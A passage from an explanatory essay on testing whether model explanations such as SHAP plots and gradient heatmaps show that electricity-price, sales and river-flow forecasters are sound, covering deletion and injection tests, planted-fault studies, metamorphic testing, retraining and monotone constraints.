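That later result is weaker support than it seems, because Mascarenhas and colleagues measure importance differently. They scale each input from 0 to 1 and multiply it by its coefficient, without first subtracting the input's average. An input that stayed at 0.5 could therefore rank highly, although its SHAP importance would be zero.

To resolve the conflict, one could train several networks on the same Nord Pool data, including prices from one, two, three and seven days before delivery, and apply both SHAP methods to the same cases. One could also raise all 24 prices from the day before delivery by €1, run each network again, and then do the same with the prices from three days before delivery. This would show which day's prices move the forecast more and expose any mix-up in the labelling of the inputs. If the older prices still ranked first, retraining without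 them would show whether the other prices can take their place.

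## When an acceptable picture is evidence of a sound model

In the German price network's gradient heatmap, the wind and solar forecasts have the negative diagonal that an expert would expect. To count this picture as evidence that the network is sound, one needs three premises:

1. The display reflects what the model computes.
2. The expectation was correct, and somebody fixed it before seeing the display.
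3. A defective model would have produced a different picture.

The strength of an acceptable picture as evidence depends on how often defective forecasters produce one too, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 80% of the forecasters that a company reviews are sound, and a sound one produces an acceptable picture nine times in ten. If a defective one does so one time in ten, an acceptable picture raises the chance that the forecaster is sound from 80% to 97%. If a defective one does so six times in ten, the chance rises to 86%. If it does so nine times in ten, the chance stays at 80%, even if the display describes the model perfectly.

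### Deletion, insertion and injection tests

A gradient by definition describes how the model's output responds to small changes in its inputs. A marginal SHAP value is determined by the model and the background data, apart from sampling error. Readers usually also assume that the forecast depends on the highest-ranked inputs, but this needs to be tested.

A deletion test replaces inputs with neutral values, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records how far the forecast moves. An insertion test starts with neutral values everywhere and restores the real inputs in the same order. If the ranking is good, the forecast should move away from the original faster during deletion, and return to it faster during insertion, than it does with a random order.

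Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, ran both tests on a single neural network that forecasts 16 days of grocery sales for 174,685 combinations of store and product, using the previous 90 days of sales and promotions. On 30 randomly chosen series, the explanation's order beat a random order by an average of 0.217 in the deletion test and 0.271 in the insertion test, where zero means no advantage. Both results are statistically significant. Across five random draws of the background data, the advantage stayed between 0.216 and 0.263 for deletion and between 0.269 and 0.284 for insertion.

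The gap varied a lot between series, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps are normally distributed, the explanation did worse than a random order for roughly one series in five in the deletion test and one in four in the insertion test. Kechyn therefore claims faithfulness for the population of series, not for each one.

A random order is also easy to beat. In sales forecasting, ranking the days by recency would probably beat it without any explanation method. Both tests measure only the size of the change in the forecast, so if the ranking uses absolute values, as importance does, an explanation with every sign reversed would get the same score. A good result therefore supports claims about which inputs matter, but not about whether they raise or lower the forecast.

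It is also somewhat unclear which explanation passed. Kechyn proposes a new method that restores groups of inputs in one fixed order and credits each group with the resulting change in the forecast, whereas Shapley's rule would average over all orders. But the tests rank single positions in the input, and their results vary with a random SHAP background sample, so the ranking probably came from the SHAP estimator that the study uses for its day-by-day plots.

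An injection test adds an artificial input with a known effect. In *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, Zhao and Ma (2025) wanted to explain an ensemble of very different forecasting models, applied to 70 series of daily Walmart sales. They trained a surrogate, made of boosted trees, to imitate the ensemble's forecasts and computed SHAP values for it. They then added an artificial price input with a known effect on the target, retrained the surrogate, and found a correlation of 0.961 between the input's SHAP values and its known effect.

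The SHAP values tracked the direction and relative size of the injected effect very well. They differed from it in scale, which correlation ignores, and Zhao and Ma attribute that difference to how they constructed the effect. They also warn against extending the result from one input's main effect to the original inputs or to interactions.

The test checks SHAP's explanation of the surrogate, which is the model they retrained, but people use the ensemble's forecasts. A surrogate can closely imitate those forecasts while using the inputs differently. For example, a surrogate for the toy forecaster could reproduce 96% of the variance in its forecasts from the daytime load alone, and SHAP would then give the night load no credit. SHAPformer's test on artificial data avoided this problem by explaining the forecaster itself.

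### Expectations that fit either sign

Suppose an analyst plots the toy forecaster's response to the night load and asks a market expert whether it makes sense. The expert can explain a falling line by inflexible plants that keep running after a busy night, and a rising line by the fact that a busy night usually comes with a busy day. Both explanations fit the toy market, where the night load has a coefficient of −1 but a correlation of +0.79 with the price. An expert who accepts either sign would also accept a defective model's picture, so the approval is not evidence that the model is sound. The inflexible-plant explanation of the French early-morning load also came after the plot.

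Writing the expectation down first helps only if it is specific enough that a model could fail to meet it. "Night load should affect the price" is too vague. An expert could instead write that the predicted noon price should fall if load before 5 am rises by one gigawatt and load for the rest of the day stays the same, and that it should rise if load rises by one gigawatt all day. The toy forecaster meets both expectations, but a model with the wrong sign on night load would fail the first.

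The analyst also needs to choose the display in advance. An analyst who can choose afterwards among a beeswarm plot, a heatmap and two definitions of SHAP has a good chance of finding a picture that looks right. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite a study in which 84% of the practitioners interviewed had seen explanation methods disagree about the same model. In 86% of the answers to an online follow-up, people either resolved such disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as using their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

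Even a model with readable weights can be reinterpreted. In *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Ben Amor and Ziel (2025) built a forecaster for the German–Luxembourg market that combines a linear regression with a recurrent neural network and a Kalman filter, which updates its estimates as new data arrive. They first fit the linear weights alone and then train all the parts together. The table shows some of the weights after joint training, for five training windows. The last row is the sum of the weights for gas, coal, oil and carbon permits.

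| Input | Jan 2022 | Jul 2022 | Jul 2023 | Jul 2024 | Jan 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecast | 0.125 | 0.043 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Wind forecast | −0.185 | −0.164 | −0.058 | −0.032 | −0.030 |
| Solar forecast | −0.090 | −0.053 | −0.030 | −0.013 | +0.004 |
| Gas price | 0.186 | 0.100 | 0.010 | −0.020 | −0.004 |
| Fuel and carbon prices, summed | 0.328 | 0.124 | 0.004 | −0.025 | −0.013 |

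More expensive gas should raise electricity prices, but the gas weight is negative in the last two windows. Ben Amor and Ziel notice that the weights of fuel prices and calendar inputs sometimes change sign, and attribute this to "overlapping economic information" rather than implausible behaviour. Their explanation is reasonable because these weights are small, the inputs are strongly correlated, and the weights for load and wind keep the expected sign in every window, before and after joint training. The gas weight also tends to rise when the coal weight falls, which they interpret as one fuel replacing the other in power generation. A regression that splits one shared signal between two similar inputs would produce the same pattern.

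Overlap between inputs also weakens the evidence from correct signs. If correlation between fuel prices can make the gas weight negative in a sound model, it can also make the weight positive in a defective one, so either sign is weak evidence of whether the model is sound.

If the fuels overlap and training only moves weight from one to another, the sum of their weights should stay positive. Assuming the inputs are on comparable scales, the sum is slightly negative in July 2024 and January 2025. This is weak evidence of a fault, because yesterday's electricity price already reflects fuel costs and can take over their role. The linear weights are also only part of the model. In the last window, joint training shrank the weight on load from 0.334 to 0.001, and Ben Amor and Ziel attribute such reductions to the other branches taking over part of the work. Raising all four fuel and carbon prices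 in the complete model would show how its forecast responds.

The paper's explanation covers fuel and calendar inputs, not the solar weight of +0.004. That weight is tiny, and Germany gets little sun in January, so it probably does no harm. But it would have failed a check, written beforehand, that required solar to have a negative weight in every window.

An expectation can also be wrong for the model being checked. Across 40 of Kechyn's series, the sales forecaster's average attribution was practically the same on promotion days as on other days (median ratio 1.02). One might expect promotions to stand out, since shops run them to sell more, but the network received only past promotions, which may have little bearing on the next 16 days.

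Reichert and colleagues expect 10% more rain to raise a river's flow, with one exception that they state in advance. High water travels faster, so a flood peak can arrive earlier, and the flow just after the peak can then be lower than it would have been without the extra rain. If they had not stated this exception, a reader might have judged a correct model faulty, or made up an explanation only after seeing the dip.

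Naviglio and Lillo compared the picture for their market model with averages taken directly from the data. This makes the expectation less dependent on anyone's opinion, but it tests only the combined pattern. In the toy market, the average price rises by 1.7 for each unit of night load, so the data would seem to contradict a forecaster that correctly gives night load a negative coefficient.

### Defective models made on purpose

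Researchers can test whether a defective model produces a different picture by deliberately training defective models. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if it happened less than 10%.

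They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of model in three ways. The table shows the average similarity for the hospital tag in the hand X-rays. Identical maps score 1, scores above 0.75 mean high similarity, and scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity.

| Comparison | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
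| Spurious against normal model, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious against normal model, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The scores in the top row are fairly high, so a user who suspects the tag can find it by explaining tagged images. The middle row covers a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks at ordinary images. With guided backpropagation, the spurious model's maps look much like the normal model's. The other two methods give less similar maps, but any two separately trained models will differ somewhat, and the difference doesn't show which one is defective. The bottom row measures false alarms. The maps often highlighted the tag even for models that ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

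Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only predictions, and the others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. Among people who had not been warned about possible spurious cues, models that relied on such cues got a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds. Explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the models. Among people who had been warned, the median was still 3 with gradient heatmaps smoothed by SmoothGrad, and fell to 2 only with a method that tests the model's use of concepts the user names.

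Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. When they scored made-up heatmaps, pure noise got 0.965 on the measure in the top row, close to the 1.000 for an ideal heatmap. They proposed testing instead whether a trained classifier can tell from a heatmap if the model relies on a cue. For each of three cues, they used simple computer-drawn shapes to train 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30.

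It was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. It beat guessing even on images that had no cue and belonged to unrelated classes, where people could see nothing unusual. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about unknown cues, often in a form that people can't perceive.

The two results are compatible. The classifier did well because it was trained on explanations from 140 labelled models, half of which had exactly the fault in question. An auditor with a single price network and a page of plots is closer to the 200 participants.

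How far this carries over to forecasters is uncertain. Both experiments used images, neither tested SHAP values, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to time series. A beeswarm plot has an advantage over a picture of a hand because it labels each input it shows. If a price forecaster used tomorrow's actual gas generation, a reader could spot the name, provided it ranked high enough to appear. A fault involving a legitimate input would be harder to spot, like the blurred background. For the river networks that linked warmth to higher flow, the plot would have a row labelled "temperature", which is a reasonable input.

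An analyst could repeat the experiment for price forecasters with modest effort by retraining the network several times on data with a planted fault, such as a reversed wind effect on cold days. Experts would then judge plots from sound and faulty networks without knowing which was which. The share of faulty networks they approved would replace the invented figures of one, six or nine in ten.

### Equally accurate models that respond differently

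Planted faults would be a minor concern if faulty models always had larger errors. With correlated inputs, they need not. Suppose actual prices follow the toy forecaster's formula plus noise with a standard deviation of 2, and a rival forecaster gives the night load a coefficient of b in place of −1. If the rival adjusts its daytime coefficient to compensate as well as possible, its average squared error rises by only

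(b + 1)² × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two loads. With b = +0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, the root mean squared error rises from 2.00 to 2.10. With a correlation of 0.99, which is realistic for neighbouring hours, it rises to 2.01. The sign is wrong, and a year or two of test data might not reveal any difference in accuracy.

Reichert and colleagues compared an LSTM network trained on 671 US river basins with two conventional hydrological models. They picked 12 basins where all three models fitted very well, with Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies of 0.82 to 0.92 in the training period. When they raised the rainfall input by 10%, all three predicted more flow. When they raised the air temperature input by 1 °C in the low, warm basins, the conventional models predicted less flow, as expected, but the network often predicted more, especially during floods.

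The two conventional models rest on the same expert knowledge as the expectation, so their agreement with it is not independent support. The researchers retrained the network on the 515, 361 and 211 lowest basins, with five random seeds each, instead of assuming it was wrong. As they removed the higher basins, the network's response to warming moved towards that of the conventional models, and with only the 211 lowest it was almost always negative. Warmth melts snow in the mountain basins, so the network had probably learned a relation there that doesn't hold in the lowlands. The response to rain hardly changed in any version.

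### Changing the inputs and recording the forecast

The most direct check is to change some inputs, rerun the forecaster and record what happens, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Adebayo and colleagues applied the same idea by adding the cue to images and counting how many predictions switched. They used that count to decide which models were spurious, and judged the heatmaps against it.

For each of the German network's training days, about 1,460 in all, an analyst could raise the wind and solar forecast by one gigawatt in every hour of the delivery day and measure the change in all 24 predicted prices. This takes only one extra run per day. The results worth recording are the typical change, the share of days on which the price rises, and the days on which it rises most.

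A second run should change a group of inputs that realistically move together. For a windy spell, that means also raising the previous day's wind forecast and lowering the previous day's prices. The German network tends to raise its own forecast in response to the higher wind forecast and lower it in response to the lower prices, so the combined effect is hard to guess from the heatmaps.

These runs measure the direction and size of an effect directly, whereas the plots show contributions that have to be converted into effects. The runs take more thought than computing time, because somebody has to choose the changes. Like marginal SHAP values, they can create impossible combinations of inputs, and they cover only the changes somebody tried. A beeswarm plot or heatmap is useful for deciding which changes to try first.

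### Testing stated rules

Metamorphic testing turns such runs into pass-or-fail tests. It doesn't require the true outcome, so it can cover conditions that have never occurred. *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing* adopted the method from software engineering because a model's average accuracy may have little relevance to a particular input. In a case study cited by Reichert and colleagues, Yang and Chui found no correlation between a model's accuracy and the consistency of its predictions.

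According to Reichert and colleagues, if only some models break a rule, those models probably need work. If all the models give similar results that break the rule, they may share a defect, or the experts may have overlooked something. Testing a single forecasting model can't distinguish these cases, so it helps to run the same tests on a simpler model, such as a linear regression. Passing the tests is also limited evidence that a model is sound. In the mountain basins, every model responded to warming in the expected way, but the network's response was smaller and smoother than the others', and the rule gave no way to tell which was closer to the truth.

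Li and colleagues do the most to check the tests themselves. Besides correct reference models, they wrote 59 deliberately broken ones, and they accept a test only if correct models pass it and the relevant broken ones fail it for the intended reason. One of the broken models is the one mentioned earlier that loses 15% of its water. Another sets storage to whatever value balances its water budget, so it passes the budget check but fails the check on storage limits.

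A third broken model caps daily runoff at 25 millimetres, so it goes wrong only in extreme storms. In trials with ten randomly generated weather records, the extreme-rain test missed this fault in four. The test therefore uses three records, and a model must pass on all three. Of the 120 ways to pick three records from those ten, 116 include at least one that exposes the fault. The third premise requires this kind of evidence, which readers of SHAP plots seldom have.

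The tests find faults in models that people use. A pre-trained LSTM for flood forecasting failed 6 of the 11 tests that applied to it. Coverage is a weakness, since 49% of model-test pairs gave no result, mostly because the model didn't output the quantities the test needed.

Electricity prices obey no conservation law, so rules for a price forecaster have to come from the auction and will be looser. Two candidates are:

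- Raising the wind forecast for all hours of both days by 10% should lower the average predicted price on at least 95% of days.
- Raising all past prices by 10% should raise the average forecast, but by no more than about 10%.

The thresholds are guesses, and an analyst should try them on a few broken forecasting models before relying on them. The main drawback is the time the test takes from experts, but a colleague can repeat it on next year's model without judging a picture.

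### Retraining

Retraining the model with different random seeds shows which parts of a picture are due to chance. If a block of negative gradients appears in all ten of ten retrained networks, it isn't due to chance. If it appears in only six, the data don't determine the sign, and explaining it in terms of power plants would be premature. Publishing the spread of each heatmap cell or beeswarm row across the retrained networks would let readers check this.

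Training several more versions of a model is practical for many forecasters, but not for those with large weather models. Kechyn's sales network takes about 18 seconds for each pass through its training data and needs 60 passes, so training ten more versions would take about three hours.

Retraining with a new random seed uses the same data, so a leaked input or a misleading correlation will come back every time. Finding these problems requires changing the training data, as in the river study. For a price forecaster, one could leave out a year or an unusual season and retrain.

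### Building the expectation into the model

A monotone constraint prevents the forecast from falling as an input rises. In boosted trees, the software rejects any split that would break this rule. In a neural network, developers can enforce it by allowing only non-negative weights on every path from the input to the forecast and using activation functions that never decrease. The constraint then holds for every possible case, including conditions absent from the training data, which testing cannot guarantee.

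That guarantee is useful only if the expectation is right. If the toy forecaster's predictions must never fall as the night load rises, its best formula is 2.1 × daytime load. Its average squared error rises by only 0.19, but when a busy night (load 1) is followed by an average day (load 0), it predicts a price of 0 where the true formula gives −1. A monotone constraint on temperature would be even worse, since demand rises in both cold and hot weather. The constraint also covers only direction, so a response with the right sign can still be ten times too large.

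If a model is constrained so that more wind can never raise its price forecast, its heatmap will have a negative diagonal whatever the data contain, so the diagonal is no longer evidence of what the model learned. The forecast error is still informative. If adding the constraint hardly changes the error, the data are compatible with the expectation that wind lowers prices, but if the error rises a lot, that expectation should be re-examined.

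Constraints can help most where conditions depart from the training data. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe work by Beucler and colleagues on three networks that imitate part of a climate model. One had no physical constraints, one was penalized in training for breaking conservation laws, and one had layers that enforced those laws exactly. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in a climate like that of its training data, but the other two were more accurate in a climate 4 °C warmer. For electricity, Ben Amor and Ziel cite Ghelasi and Ziel, who suggest using economic theory to limit the coefficients of linear price models when forecasting further ahead.

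A more drastic option is to replace the black box. Naviglio and Lillo used the shapes in their network's SHAP values to write a short formula, in which the response to past trades levels off and depends on whether the last trade moved the price. The formula outperformed a standard linear model and forecast about as well as the network. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the network works the same way, as the toy forecaster's rivals show. But anyone who forecasts with the formula no longer needs to know how the network works, because they can work out the response to each input from the formula itself.
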